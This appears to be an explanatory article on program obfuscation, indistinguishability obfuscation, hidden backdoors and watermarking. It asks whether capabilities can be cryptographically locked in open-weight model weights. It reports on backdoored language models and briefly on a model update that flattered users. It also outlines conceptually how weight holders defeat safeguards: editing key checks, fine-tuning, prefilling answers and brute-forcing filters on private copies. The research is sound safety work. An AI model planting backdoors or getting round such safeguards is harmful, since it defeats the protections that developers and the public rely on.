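# Program obfuscation, hidden backdoors and watermarking: what cryptography implies about locking capabilities in neural network weights

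## What would it mean to lock a capability inside weights that anyone can download?

Program obfuscation is the branch of cryptography that studies how to rewrite a program so that it still does its job but its code reveals as little as possible about how. Formal work on it began in 2001. More recently, cryptographers have applied its methods to neural networks, the kind of program behind today's AI models, to study what can be hidden in a network from someone who can read all of it. They have also studied backdoors (hidden behaviour that appears only on inputs containing a secret trigger) and watermarks (hidden marks in a program, a model or its output that show where it came from).

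Several companies publish capable AI models for anyone to download, and a model that helps a vaccine researcher may also help someone who wants to build a weapon. Before publishing a model, a developer might therefore want to lock one capability, meaning a kind of task the model can perform, such as giving expert help in virology. The rest of the model should still work. Whether this is possible depends on what people can do with the file once they have downloaded it.

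### What a weight holder can do

A neural network turns an input into an output through many layers of arithmetic. Each layer multiplies the numbers it receives by stored numbers called weights (or parameters), adds up the products and passes the results on. Training sets the weights, and a large language model has billions of them. *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) defines an open-weight model as one whose weights anyone can freely download. In *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) prefer this term to "open source" because developers usually keep the training data and training code to themselves.

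A weight holder is a person who has the full weights and can compute anything feasible from them. The holder can run the model privately, so nobody else sees the requests, and can leave out any separate filter program that the developer supplied to screen them. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, call leaving out such a filter trivial. The holder can also read every weight and every intermediate number that the network computes. Because the weights are numbers in a file, the holder can change them too.

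The change that adds an ability can be very small. *WeightCode* (2026) reports an edit to 257 weights in a Transformer (the network design behind most language models) trained to carry out simple written commands. The training data had included the word "jump" only on its own, and the network failed every command that combined it with other words. The edit moved the network's internal representation of "jump" to the average of those for "walk", "look" and "run", and added an output for the new action. Success on the combined commands rose from 0% to 99.8%, and the old commands worked as before. This is a toy task, but it shows that a person can add an ability without further training.

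More often, people fine-tune the model, meaning they train it further on new data. Casper and colleagues report that there are thousands of open-weight text models fine-tuned specifically to disable safeguards. Anyone with the weights can also merge the model with another, prune it (delete some weights), quantize it (store the weights at lower precision) or distil it (train a second model to imitate it).

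The developer can't reverse any of this. In April 2025 outside testers found that an update of GPT-4o, which OpenAI runs on its own servers, flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and OpenAI restored the previous version. Casper and colleagues point out that OpenAI can't do the same for its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, which had over 3 million downloads a month when they wrote.

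Tse and colleagues sort possible attackers into four groups, from ordinary users with off-the-shelf tools to organisations with resources comparable to the developer's. Few people have the skill for the harder modifications, but a professional team can strip out the safeguards and republish the result for ordinary users to download. So a lock on published weights has to hold against the most capable person who will bother to attack it. Fewer people can attack the largest models, since fine-tuning them takes substantial computing power and expertise.

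### Keyed locks and built-in filters

One of two recurring designs is the keyed lock, which releases a capability only to someone who supplies a secret key. For example, a developer could publish a model that answers ordinary biology questions for everyone, but answers advanced virology questions only if the prompt contains a long password given to vetted laboratories. *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (Kalavasis, Karbasi and colleagues, 2024) describes a construction with this structure, though it presents it as an attack. In that construction, the published language model contains two models, one that answers normally and a malicious one that runs only when the prompt contains a secret key. Replacing the malicious model with a virology expert would turn the backdoor into a keyed lock.

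A built-in filter is a mechanism inside the model that refuses some requests because of their content. For example, a chat model may be trained to decline when a user asks how to make a virus more transmissible. No key is involved, so everyone who asks gets the same refusal. A weight holder cannot just leave the filter out, because it is part of the weights. However, *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) finds that such safeguards are much easier to remove from open-weight models than from closed ones.

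Like most of cryptography, a keyed lock relies on a secret that the honest user knows and the attacker does not. A built-in filter involves no such secret, so anyone who holds the weights has all the information that the honest user has. A keyed lock would also provide a way to admit some people and exclude others, which Tse and colleagues say an open release lacks. But if one laboratory leaks the password, the developer cannot change the lock on copies that people already have.

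A developer can avoid the problem by not handing over a usable model, for example by tying the model to special hardware or encrypting it so that only the developer can prepare inputs for it. Casper and colleagues do not count these as open-weight releases, because the user cannot run the full model independently.

### Three goals that people confuse

People use the word "lock" for at least three different things, and a method can achieve one of them without the others.

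| Goal | Who attacks | What the attacker wants | What counts as a successful attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hiding information in the weights | A weight holder who reads and analyses the file | The key, the locked knowledge, or just whether a lock exists | Learning it with a feasible amount of computing |
| Making behaviour depend on a key or on the request | Anyone who can submit inputs, with or without the weights | The restricted answers | Getting them without the key, or getting past the refusal |
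| Keeping a property in place when the weights change | A weight holder who edits, fine-tunes or merges | A model that still works well but no longer has the safeguard | Producing one for far less effort than training the capability from scratch |

The password in the virology model might be impossible to find, which would meet the first goal as far as the key is concerned. Someone with the weights could still fine-tune the unlocked part of the model on virology papers until the password no longer mattered. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) therefore treats surviving further training as a separate property from being undetectable.

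A single row of the table can cover several tasks. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (2026) distinguishes between reconstructing the exact condition that triggers a backdoor, detecting that a backdoor is present, finding one input that triggers it, and removing the behaviour without identifying the condition. Its theorems concern only reconstruction, but someone who wants to defeat a lock may need only removal.

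The third goal, tamper resistance, also differs in being a matter of degree. It is the amount of effort a weight holder needs to undo a safeguard or restore a capability. *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues, 2025), for instance, aims for safeguards that survive hundreds of steps of fine-tuning, whereas a few steps remove ordinary refusal training. Casper and colleagues argue that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any model's safeguards, and that the realistic aim is to make this onerous. They add that an attack of thousands of steps may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars.

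### Why turn to cryptography?

Most of the evidence about safeguards comes from experiments in which researchers build a defence, attack it in several ways and report whether it held. But there are many possible attacks. Even a standard fine-tuning attack can vary in its data, number of steps, training algorithm and learning rate (the size of each adjustment), and Casper and colleagues judge exhaustive testing to be computationally prohibitive. Defences that withstand some attacks have failed against others. Goldwasser and colleagues warn that without formal definitions and proofs, such work can turn into "cat-and-mouse games".

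A cryptographic proof covers every attacker with limited computing time, including those who use methods nobody has thought of yet. No amount of testing can do that. But the cryptographer has to define exactly what the attacker may do and what counts as success, and the proof covers nothing else. For example, a theorem about attackers who read the weights does not cover attackers who change them.

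The theorems are also about programs, which cryptographers usually write as Boolean circuits, networks of AND, OR and NOT gates that take in bits and put out bits. They apply to neural networks because a neural network can be written as a circuit. In a sense, every chip that runs a network already does this, since it multiplies and adds using such gates. Kalavasis and colleagues prove a precise version, in which a circuit takes the first *k* binary digits of each input number and puts out bits that are read as a number. If the network's output never changes more than *L* times as fast as its input, the circuit's output differs from the network's by at most *L*/2^*k*. With *L* = 1 and *k* = 20, that is less than one millionth. Language models are even easier to write as circuits, because text already comes in discrete units.

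A circuit can also be converted into a network. For example, a neuron that adds two inputs, each 0 or 1, and outputs 1 only when the sum exceeds 1.5 is an AND gate. So one can turn a network into a circuit, apply a cryptographic method to it, and turn the result back into a network.

Both conversions are polynomial, meaning that the size of the result grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the original. That is enough for a theorem, but the result may still be too large to run. If the size is squared, for example, an original of size one billion becomes a result of size one billion billion.

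### What "secure" means

In these theorems the attacker is an efficient adversary, meaning that its running time grows at most polynomially with the security parameter λ, a number that sets the level of security. For a password, λ can be the length in bits. Checking one password takes little work even when λ is large, but trying all of them takes 2^λ attempts. With λ = 128, an attacker who tries a trillion passwords a second needs about 10^19 years to try them all, and each extra bit doubles the time.

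The attacker might still guess right the first time, so a definition cannot require the chance of success to be zero. It instead requires the chance to be negligible, which means that for every polynomial *p*, it is below 1/*p*(λ) once λ is large enough. For example, 1/2^λ is negligible, but 1/λ^10 is not. *Computational Secrecy*, a set of MIT lecture notes, gives the intuition that an event of negligible probability looks to an efficient algorithm as if it never occurred. Repeating the attempt does not help the attacker, because the total chance of success over a polynomial number of tries is still negligible.

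Most cryptography guarantees security only against efficient attackers, which is weaker than security against attackers with unlimited time. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) makes this distinction for backdoors, contrasting those that no efficient algorithm can detect with those that no algorithm can detect, however long it runs.

The definitions also describe security as the security parameter λ grows, while a published model is one file of one size. The designer of a password can choose λ freely, but *Towards Provable (In)Secure Model Weight Release Schemes* (2025), which applies cryptographic definitions to the release of weights, notes that the scheme itself often fixes λ, for example through the size of the model. A proof about sufficiently large λ then doesn't establish how secure the actual file is.

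Nearly all of these guarantees also rest on an assumption, the most basic being that one-way functions exist. A one-way function is easy to compute but hard to invert. Given its output for a random input, an efficient adversary has only a negligible chance of finding any input that produces that output. Password systems rely on this when they store the function's output instead of the password, then apply the function to each login attempt and compare the outputs.

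Nobody has proved that one-way functions exist. *A Course in Theory of Cryptography* (Garg, 2026) explains that a proof would imply P ≠ NP, the famous open conjecture that some problems with easily checked solutions are hard to solve. In November 2026 Anthropic published a proof of an algebraic analogue of that conjecture, but according to Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026), the result does not supply a technique for proving P ≠ NP. Even P ≠ NP might not be enough for a lock, because it would mean only that some instances of a problem are hard, and a lock with a randomly chosen key needs random instances to be hard.

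Cryptographers pick a well-studied problem, such as factoring large numbers or learning with errors (LWE, solving linear equations with small random errors), and assume it is hard. They then prove that anyone who could break the lock could also solve the problem, so the lock is only as reliable as that assumption.

### From the password to the capability

A one-way function already improves the virology lock. The naive version compares the password in the prompt with a copy stored in the model, so anyone who reads the code has the key, as Kalavasis and colleagues observe of their own simplest backdoor. If the developer stores only the one-way function's scrambled output for the password, the model can still check what the user enters, but someone reading the code cannot recover the password.

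That protects the password but leaves the capability exposed. An attacker with only black-box access, who can submit inputs and see outputs but nothing else, is reduced to guessing passwords. Anyone who holds the weights has white-box access, which means having the full description of a program or network, including every weight. They can look for the place where the model compares the two values and edit it so that the check always passes, as people have long done with copy-protected software. Or they can skip the check and run the dormant model directly.

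A keyed lock therefore needs code so tangled that a reader can't find the key check or separate it from the capability it protects. Ideally, reading the code (white-box access) would reveal no more than running it (black-box access). Cryptographers call this virtual black-box obfuscation (VBB), and they have known since 2001 that no method achieves it for every program.

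## Can a program be made to reveal nothing but its outputs?

*On the (Im)possibility of Obfuscating Programs*, by Barak, Goldreich and colleagues (2001; full journal version 2012), gave a precise definition of a virtual black box and proved that no obfuscation method can meet it for every program. The theorem leaves open whether particular programs, including published models, can hide some information from people who have the code.

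### The definition

An obfuscator is a procedure *O*, usually one that makes random choices, that takes in a circuit *C* and puts out another circuit *O*(*C*). Barak and colleagues require three things of it:

- *O*(*C*) computes the same function as *C*.
- *O*(*C*) is at most polynomially larger than *C*.
- For every efficient adversary *A* there is an efficient simulator *S* and a negligible function α such that, for every circuit *C*, |Pr[*A*(*O*(*C*)) = 1] − Pr[*S*^*C* = 1]| ≤ α(|*C*|).

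The third condition is the virtual black-box property. The adversary *A* reads the obfuscated code and outputs 0 or 1. The simulator *S* also outputs 0 or 1, but it gets only the size of *C*, written |*C*|, and black-box access to *C*, which the superscript denotes. *S* must output 1 almost exactly as often as *A* does.

If someone without the code can do as well as *A*, the code did not help *A*. Suppose *A* tries to work out the first bit of the virology lock's randomly chosen password from the weights. The simulator can only submit prompts, so it does no better than a coin flip, and under the definition *A* can't do noticeably better either. The condition also covers attackers who edit the code, because editing a copy and running it is an efficient computation that *A* may carry out.

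Barak and colleagues limited *A*'s output to a single bit because allowing longer outputs would make the definition trivially impossible to meet. *A* could then simply print *O*(*C*), a working copy of the program, which the simulator could not do for any program that is hard to learn from queries. Ruling out the weaker, single-bit definition gives a stronger impossibility result.

Some programs meet the definition trivially. If a program adds a fixed number to its input, one query reveals the number, and reading the code reveals nothing more. The same is true of any function that a person can learn exactly by submitting inputs, so a counterexample needs a function that nobody can learn this way.

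### Two programs that defeat every obfuscator

Choose two random strings *a* and *b*, each *k* bits long, and write two programs:

- Vault(*x*) returns *b* if *x* = *a*, and *k* zeros otherwise.
- Tester(*P*) returns 1 if *P*(*a*) = *b*, and 0 otherwise.

Vault is a keyed lock in miniature, in which the password *a* releases the secret *b*. Tester takes in the code of another program *P*, runs it on *a* and checks whether *b* comes out. (It stops *P* after a set number of steps, in case *P* would run forever.)

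Suppose someone obfuscates both programs and gives them to an attacker, who runs the obfuscated Tester on the code of the obfuscated Vault. The answer is always 1, because obfuscation leaves both functions unchanged. The attacker can get this answer without understanding either program or finding *a* or *b*.

The same attack on Zero, a program that returns *k* zeros whatever the input, gives 1 only if *b* is all zeros, which has probability 1/2^*k*. So a person with the code can tell Vault from Zero practically every time.

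The simulator cannot do this. It can submit inputs to Vault, which returns 0 unless the input is *a*, and programs to Tester, which returns 0 unless the program maps *a* to *b*. A program that returns the same value on every input can be written without knowing *a*, but it passes only if that value is *b*.

With *k* = 128, there are about 3.4 × 10^38 possible values of *a*, and as many of *b*. A simulator that makes a trillion queries has roughly a 3 in 10^27 chance of getting an informative answer. It can almost never tell Vault from Zero, so it must output 1 about equally often in both cases. The attacker with the code always outputs 1 in one case and almost never in the other. No simulator can match that, so the obfuscator fails the definition.

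This argument holds however the obfuscator works. Barak and colleagues attribute the result to a basic difference between having a program and only being able to query it. A program is a short description of a function that can be given to another program as input, and someone who can only submit queries doesn't have that description.

### From two programs to one circuit

The definition concerns a single program, so the proof has to combine Vault and Tester into one program with an extra input bit. If the bit is 0, the combined program runs Vault on the rest of the input, and if it is 1, it runs Tester. The attacker makes two copies of the obfuscated code, fixes the bit at 0 in one and at 1 in the other, and runs the Tester copy on the Vault copy. Querying the combined program is no more useful than querying Vault and Tester separately, so the simulator still fails.

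That settles the question for programs that accept inputs of any length. Circuits are harder to handle because they have a fixed number of input wires. The Vault copy is as large as the whole obfuscated circuit, so it is too large for the Tester copy to take as input. Adding input wires doesn't help, because that makes the whole circuit larger as well.

Barak and colleagues get around this by letting the attacker feed in the Vault copy one gate at a time. They replace Tester with a circuit that contains a secret encryption key and performs three operations:

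1. It returns the bits of *a* in encrypted form.
2. Given two encrypted bits and a type of gate, such as AND, it returns the gate's output, also encrypted.
3. Given *k* encrypted bits, it decrypts them and returns *a* if they spell out *b*.

The attacker can see every gate in the Vault copy, so they can start from the encrypted bits of *a* and ask for the encrypted output of each gate in turn. This gives them an encryption of *b*, Vault's output on *a*, which they submit to the final check to receive *a*. Running the copy on *a* then shows whether it is Vault or Zero. If the copy has a million gates and *k* = 128, the attack takes 128 queries for the encrypted bits of *a*, a million for the gates and one for the check. Each query is short, however large the circuit.

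The simulator can also use all three operations, but it has no circuit to evaluate. It holds encrypted bits that it cannot read, and it can assemble a set that decrypts to *b* only by luck. Barak and colleagues prove that the encryption stays secure even against someone who can use the gate operation freely.

The proof needs encryption of this kind, which exists if one-way functions do. An efficient obfuscator would itself supply a one-way function, because obfuscating a program that returns a secret bit on a single secret input would be easy to do but hard to undo, since anyone who recovered the bit from the code would have broken the obfuscation. If an efficient obfuscator existed, the encryption would therefore exist too, and the proof would rule the obfuscator out. So the impossibility of efficient obfuscators rests on no unproven assumption, unlike most results in cryptography.

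### How far the result extends

The code can reveal far more than one bit. Barak and colleagues add a part to the combined circuit that, on input *a*, returns the source code of the Tester part and a random string. An attacker who has found *a* can then rebuild the entire original program from any circuit that computes the same function, in time roughly quadratic in that circuit's running time. Someone with only black-box access cannot tell even one bit of the random string from a coin flip. Giving the obfuscator unlimited computing time makes no difference, because the weakness lies in the function itself.

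The same trick produces cryptographic tools that are secure until someone publishes their code. For example, an ordinary digital signature scheme can be modified so that each signature includes the output of one of these unobfuscatable programs and a copy of the signing key masked by the program's random string. People who see only the signatures learn nothing useful, but anyone who has a program that produces them can recover the string and unmask the key, however well the program is scrambled. So no general obfuscation method can make signing programs safe to publish.

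**Shallow circuits.** Barak and colleagues show that the counterexamples fit into constant-depth threshold circuits, in which the number of layers stays fixed as the input grows. A threshold gate outputs 1 when enough of its inputs are 1, much like a simple neuron, so a neural network is complex enough to contain the counterexamples. This version of the result assumes that it is hard to factor Blum integers (products of two primes that each leave remainder 3 when divided by 4).

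Transformers are closely related to these circuits. *The Parallelism Tradeoff* (2022) proves that a constant-depth threshold circuit can simulate any transformer whose numerical precision grows only logarithmically with input length. The converse matters more for obfuscation, because it determines whether a transformer can contain the counterexample. *Pause Tokens Strictly Increase the Expressivity of Constant-Depth Transformers* (2025) shows how to turn the description of such a circuit into a transformer's parameters, provided the input includes enough filler tokens. It should therefore be possible to build a transformer that no method can obfuscate, so the theorem still holds when restricted to transformers, although training on ordinary text wouldn't produce such a transformer.

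The original definition assumes that the attacker has only the obfuscated program. *On the Impossibility of Obfuscation with Auxiliary Input* (Goldwasser and Kalai, 2005) argues that this is unrealistic. In one of its examples, Alice gives her assistant Bob an obfuscated program that decrypts only her messages about travel. A month later she gives him another that decrypts only messages about recruiting. Both programs contain the same secret key, so each provides extra information about the other. The same is true when a developer publishes two versions of a model with the same lock.

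Goldwasser and Kalai therefore give the attacker and the simulator the same extra information, and ask again whether having the code helps the attacker. They prove that many natural functions can't be obfuscated under this definition, even when the extra information is unrelated to the particular program. Their examples are filter functions, which release an answer only if the user solves a puzzle included in the request. For example, a certificate authority could issue a signed certificate only to a user who proves their identity with a secret number. If the puzzles come from a sufficiently general, NP-complete class and the answers come from a standard cryptographic function, no obfuscator can protect the program in this sense. Such programs are worryingly similar to a keyed lock, although the lock on the virology model has one fixed password rather than a different puzzle for each request.

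*The Impossibility of Obfuscation with Auxiliary Input or a Universal Simulator* (Bitansky, Canetti and colleagues, 2014) extends the result to every family of functions whose outputs look random enough, assuming that a weaker form of obfuscation, indistinguishability obfuscation, exists. These families include standard encryption schemes and pseudorandom functions (functions with a secret key whose outputs look random to anyone without it). In the case where the extra information may depend on the program, the proof uses an encrypted bit that can be read only with a small circuit that reproduces the function's outputs on a certain list of inputs. Anyone who holds the obfuscated program already has such a circuit, but someone with only black-box access cannot build one, because the outputs they collect look random and cannot be compressed. Neither paper deals with trained language models,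 though a lock added to one might well contain such a function.

Developers of neural networks often tolerate small errors, for example when they store weights at lower precision. So a lock designer might accept an obfuscated model that sometimes answers differently from the original. This could defeat the attack above if the obfuscated program gave wrong answers at the points the attacker needs.

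Barak and colleagues address the case where the obfuscated program has a small chance of being wrong on any given input. They modify the construction so that the attacker can replace each encrypted bit with a fresh encryption of the same bit before using it. A query to the gate operation then depends only on the two hidden bits and the type of gate, which gives 64 combinations, so the chance of a wrong answer is at most 64 times the program's error rate. They leave open the case where the program may always be wrong on some share of inputs.

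*On the Impossibility of Approximate Obfuscation and Applications to Resettable Cryptography* (Bitansky and Paneth, 2012) closed most of that gap. It constructs functions that cannot be obfuscated even if the new program only has to match the original on slightly more than half of random inputs. Below half, the program no longer determines which function it is supposed to approximate. The proof assumes the existence of trapdoor permutations, scrambling functions that are easy to reverse with a secret and hard to reverse without it. Under the weaker assumption that one-way functions exist, the paper also rules out obfuscated programs that never give a wrong answer but almost always return no answer.

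Canetti, Kalai and Paneth show that the impossibility also holds when the obfuscator and the program can both consult a shared random function, an idealisation that makes many other cryptographic tasks easier. *Impossibility of Quantum Virtual Black-Box Obfuscation of Classical Circuits* (2020) extends the result to quantum methods of obfuscating ordinary circuits.

### What the theorem rules out

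No single method can make every program's code no more useful than black-box access to the program. To prove this, Barak and colleagues needed only one family of programs on which every method fails, and they describe their example as "somewhat contrived". It contains a part that gives out encrypted pieces of its own password and lets the user compute with them. A developer who wants to lock a model has no reason to include such a part.

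The theorem therefore leaves open whether a given language model can be obfuscated, and there is no proof that it can't be. Bitansky and colleagues wrote in 2014 that it was still not well understood which programs allow virtual black-box obfuscation. Researchers had found methods only for a few restricted and mostly simple classes of programs, none of them resembling a language model, and there is no known way to obfuscate such a model.

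A developer can't argue that a lock is safe by running the model through a general-purpose obfuscator and citing a guarantee that covers all programs, because no such guarantee can be true. They would need a proof about their own lock, or a weaker guarantee. Barak and colleagues proposed some weaker definitions, including indistinguishability obfuscation, which their theorem does not rule out.

### Does this make tamper resistance impossible?

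The impossibility of perfect obfuscation does not imply that tamper resistance is impossible, because something weaker might be enough. Perfect obfuscation would provide a strong kind of tamper resistance: someone who held the weights could still edit or fine-tune the model, but would get no further than someone who could only query it.

Filling the gap would require showing that this model's code leaks something, that the leak helps to restore the locked capability, and that restoring it takes few resources. The theorem establishes none of these. Virtual black-box obfuscation fails if the code reveals even one bit that queries would not. In the two-program proof, the attacker learns only that Vault is not Zero. The equivalent for a locked model might be learning that the model has a lock, which the developer may well have announced at release.

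The theorem also doesn't account for how much work it takes to remove a safeguard. Tamirisa and colleagues measure tamper resistance by how many steps of fine-tuning a safeguard survives, and the difference between ten steps and a million matters a great deal to a developer. The cryptographic definition treats both as efficient, as long as the number of steps grows polynomially. A safeguard that costs a million dollars to remove would not meet the definition, but it would stop most people who might want to remove it.

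Other reasons to be pessimistic about tamper resistance include the argument by Casper and colleagues that enough fine-tuning can undo any safeguard. That argument is about how much a model can learn from further training, and it does not depend on the 2001 theorem.

### What would a perfect black box give?

Suppose someone did find a way to obfuscate one particular language model perfectly. Kalavasis and colleagues describe why this would appeal to companies that now offer only black-box access to their best models. A company could give customers an obfuscated copy to run on their own computers, and they would learn nothing beyond its outputs. The company would no longer have to pay for answering their queries.

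This would be less safe than running the model as a service. A company that hosts a model can limit the number of requests, look for suspicious ones, close accounts and fix weaknesses as they are found. It can do none of this once an attacker has a copy of the program. The attacker can make a thousand more copies, run them day and night, and restart any conversation from any point.

Unlimited queries are a serious problem for a filter but hardly any problem for a well-chosen key. Suppose that one in every million variations of a forbidden request gets past a model's built-in filter. If a hosted service closes an account after 100 suspicious requests, an attacker with one account has about a 1 in 10,000 chance of success. An attacker with a private copy can try ten million variations and will almost certainly find one that works. Ten million guesses at a 128-bit key would have about a 3 in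 10^32 chance of success.

Perfect obfuscation would not fix the filter, because a prompt that defeats a refusal is an ordinary input, and the obfuscated model must give the same output as the original. *Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning* argues that people who host a model themselves may not need to change its weights, since they can manipulate prompts or the model's internal representations with far fewer resources. A perfect black box would stop them from manipulating the internal representations, but not the prompts.

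It also matters which function the developer obfuscates. A language model computes a probability for each possible next word, given any text so far. If the obfuscated program exposes that function, an attacker can write the opening of a compliant answer and have the model continue it. The developer could prevent this by obfuscating the whole chat program, so that users can submit only their own side of a conversation. Obfuscation hides how a program computes its outputs, but the developer still has to decide which outputs are safe to release to anyone.

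An attacker can also use the outputs to train another model. Once they find a prompt that gets past the filter, they can collect thousands of answers and fine-tune an open-weight model on them. The new model has no filter, and its weights are readable. With a keyed lock, an attacker without the password never sees the restricted answers, so they cannot collect them. But a member of a vetted laboratory who has the password could record the virology answers and train an unlocked model on them without revealing the password or breaking the obfuscation.

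## What can indistinguishability obfuscation hide, and could it be run on a large model?

Indistinguishability obfuscation (iO) hides which of several equivalent programs a developer started from. This guarantee is weaker than that of virtual black-box obfuscation, and cryptographers can achieve it under assumptions most of them consider reasonable. In principle, a developer could use iO to protect a model with a built-in filter. But the argument for this relies on conditions that trained models don't meet, and the provably secure constructions are far too slow to run on any model.

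### The definition

The formulas (*x* + 1)² and *x*² + 2*x* + 1 give the same answer for every *x*, but through different steps. An iO scheme rewrites either formula so that a reader can't tell which one it started from.

Jain, Lin and Sahai (2020), in *Indistinguishability Obfuscation from Well-Founded Assumptions*, set two conditions:

- The obfuscated circuit gives the same output as the original on every input.
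- If two circuits have the same size, the same input and output lengths, and the same output on every input, then no efficient adversary can tell their obfuscated versions apart.

To test the second condition, imagine that someone secretly flips a coin to choose one of the two circuits, obfuscates it and gives the result to an attacker. The attacker knows both original circuits and guesses which one was chosen. The condition holds if the attacker's chance of being right exceeds 1/2 by at most a negligible amount. The two circuits must be the same size because the obfuscated version may reveal the original's size, but a developer can pad the smaller circuit with gates that do nothing.

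The 2001 counterexample does not affect iO, because iO's definition has no simulator and makes no comparison with black-box access. iO only has to make two programs look alike if they give the same output on every input, and Vault and Zero give different outputs on the secret input *a*.

On the other hand, the definition doesn't promise that any particular fact stays hidden. Barak and colleagues gave an example of an obfuscator that satisfies it perfectly. The obfuscator replaces each circuit with the first one, in alphabetical order, that has the same size and computes the same function. Two equivalent circuits then become the very same circuit, so nobody can tell which one the developer started from. Yet that circuit might be easy to read. (Finding it would take far too long in practice, unless P = NP.)

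### Why iO is the best possible obfuscation

Goldwasser and Rothblum showed in *On Best-Possible Obfuscation* (2007) that an efficient iO scheme hides everything that any other method could hide. To see why, suppose another method, Best, hides a secret in a program *P* by turning it into Best(*P*).

1. Pad *P* until it is as large as Best(*P*). The two programs now have the same size and compute the same function.
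2. Apply iO to both. By definition, no efficient adversary can tell the results apart.
3. Suppose an attacker could extract the secret from iO(*P*). The same attack would have to work on iO(Best(*P*)), because otherwise its success or failure would tell the two apart.
4. Anyone who has Best(*P*) can apply iO to it themselves and then run the attack. So Best did not hide the secret after all.

A developer therefore doesn't have to search for a better obfuscator for each program. But if no method can hide a certain secret, iO can't hide it either, and the theorem doesn't identify which secrets are impossible to hide. To show that iO hides a particular secret, a cryptographer usually has to find a second program that computes the same function without containing the secret.

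### Applying iO to a built-in filter

Suppose a developer has a model M that is good at virology, and a filter that decides from the text of a request whether to answer it. The published program returns M's answer if the filter permits the request, and a fixed refusal otherwise. Suppose the developer could instead put the same filter in front of another model, M′, that gives exactly the same answer as M to every permitted request but lacks the rest of M's virology knowledge.

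The two filtered programs compute the same function, because M and M′ agree on permitted requests and both programs return the same refusal on all others. Once the developer pads the programs to the same size, iO makes them indistinguishable, so the weight holder gains nothing from M that they would not have gained from M′.

For example, suppose an attacker has a procedure that recovers a virology expert from the obfuscated program containing M. If it failed on the program containing M′, anyone could tell the two programs apart by running the procedure and giving the result a virology exam, and iO would be broken. As with a virtual black box, the guarantee also covers attackers who edit or fine-tune the program.

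The attacker can still train the program on virology papers from elsewhere, but iO guarantees that this would work no better than training the program containing M′ on the same papers.

The guarantee holds as long as M′ exists, even if nobody knows how to find it. This is the main attraction of the idea, since a developer who had M′ could publish it without a filter or obfuscation.

(The argument does not carry over directly to a keyed lock, because a locked M and a locked M′ give different answers to someone who enters the key.)

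### Where the filter argument fails

An M′ that lacks the dangerous knowledge may not exist. M′ has to reproduce every permitted answer, including those about general biology, laboratory methods and published papers. If those answers draw on most of M's knowledge of viruses, any model that reproduces them must contain that knowledge too. Requests that the filter wrongly allows also count as permitted, so M′ has to reproduce any dangerous answer that a cleverly worded prompt gets out of M. iO, like a perfect black box, would preserve all of these failures.

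The filtered versions of M and M′ must also give the same output on every possible prompt. If a model accepts prompts of up to 1,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) from a vocabulary of 100,000, there are about 10^5000 of these. Two separately trained networks never match on all of them, even when trained on the same data. If the filtered programs differ on even one prompt, iO doesn't guarantee that their obfuscated versions are indistinguishable, and anyone who knows that prompt can tell them apart by running them on it.

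A developer could guarantee exact agreement by design, for example by having M send all virology questions to a separate block of weights that nothing else uses. If the filter refuses those questions, the block never runs, and deleting it changes no output. But then the developer could delete the block before publishing the model.

So iO would help only if a suitable M′ exists and the developer can't find it. In that case the developer has no obvious way to know that the guarantee applies. Testing can't establish agreement on all 10^5000 prompts, and deciding whether two arbitrary circuits always agree is computationally hard.

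### Does iO exist?

Barak and colleagues proposed the definition in 2001 but had no efficient way to meet it. Garg and colleagues published the first general-purpose candidate in 2013. It used multilinear maps, which let anyone multiply several hidden numbers and check whether the result is zero. *Lower Bounds on the Overhead of Indistinguishability Obfuscation* (Lu, Mazor and colleagues, 2026) recounts that the assumption behind this candidate turned out to be false.

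Other cryptographers then tried to get by with simpler maps. From 2016 Huijia Lin reduced the number of hidden numbers that the map has to multiply from 30 to 3. If it could be reduced to two, then pairings would be enough. A pairing is a way of multiplying two hidden numbers using elliptic curves, and cryptographers have used them for decades. Jain, Lin and Sahai reached this goal in 2020, in a paper that appeared at a conference the following year. Their construction rests on four assumptions:

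- Certain problems about pairings are hard.
- Learning with errors (LWE) is hard.
- Learning parity with noise (LPN) is hard. This resembles LWE, except that most of the equations are exactly right and a few are completely wrong.
- A very simple kind of pseudorandom generator exists, in which each output bit depends on only a few input bits.

Cryptographers had studied all four for years, for reasons unrelated to obfuscation. The same three researchers later removed the need for LWE. *Indistinguishability Obfuscation from Bilinear Maps and LPN Variants* (Ragavan, Vafa and Vaikuntanathan, 2024) then replaced the simple generator with a second version of LPN.

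The provable schemes build on functional encryption, in which a key for a function *f* lets its holder learn *f*(*x*) from an encryption of *x*, and nothing else about *x*. In outline, the developer publishes an encryption of the program and a series of keys. The first key turns this encryption into two new ones, one of the program followed by a 0 and one of the program followed by a 1. The user keeps the one that matches the first bit of their input and applies the next key to it. After the last bit, the user has an encryption of the program and their whole input, and a final key reveals the program's output without decrypting the program.

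The security proof for this method handles the possible inputs one at a time, and a program with *n* input bits has 2^*n* of them. The attacker may gain a tiny advantage for each input, so the proof works only if that advantage is well below 1/2^*n*. Ordinary hardness assumptions don't guarantee this, so the schemes assume subexponential hardness: for some fixed ε > 0 and security parameter λ, an attacker who runs for 2^(λ^ε) steps still has only about a 1/2^(λ^ε) chance of success. The developer can then choose λ large enough to make that chance well below 1/2^*n*.

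A large quantum computer would break the pairings, so *Lattice-based Obfuscation from NTRU and Equivocal LWE* (Cini, Lai and Woo, 2025) describes the constructions of Jain, Lin and Sahai as not secure against quantum attackers. This weakness has led to a second line of work based only on lattices, the regular grids of points in many dimensions that underlie LWE. An early example, *Factoring and Pairings are not Necessary for iO* (Brakerski, Döttling and colleagues, 2020), assumes that certain LWE-based encryption schemes stay secure even when they encrypt their own keys and some of their randomness leaks.

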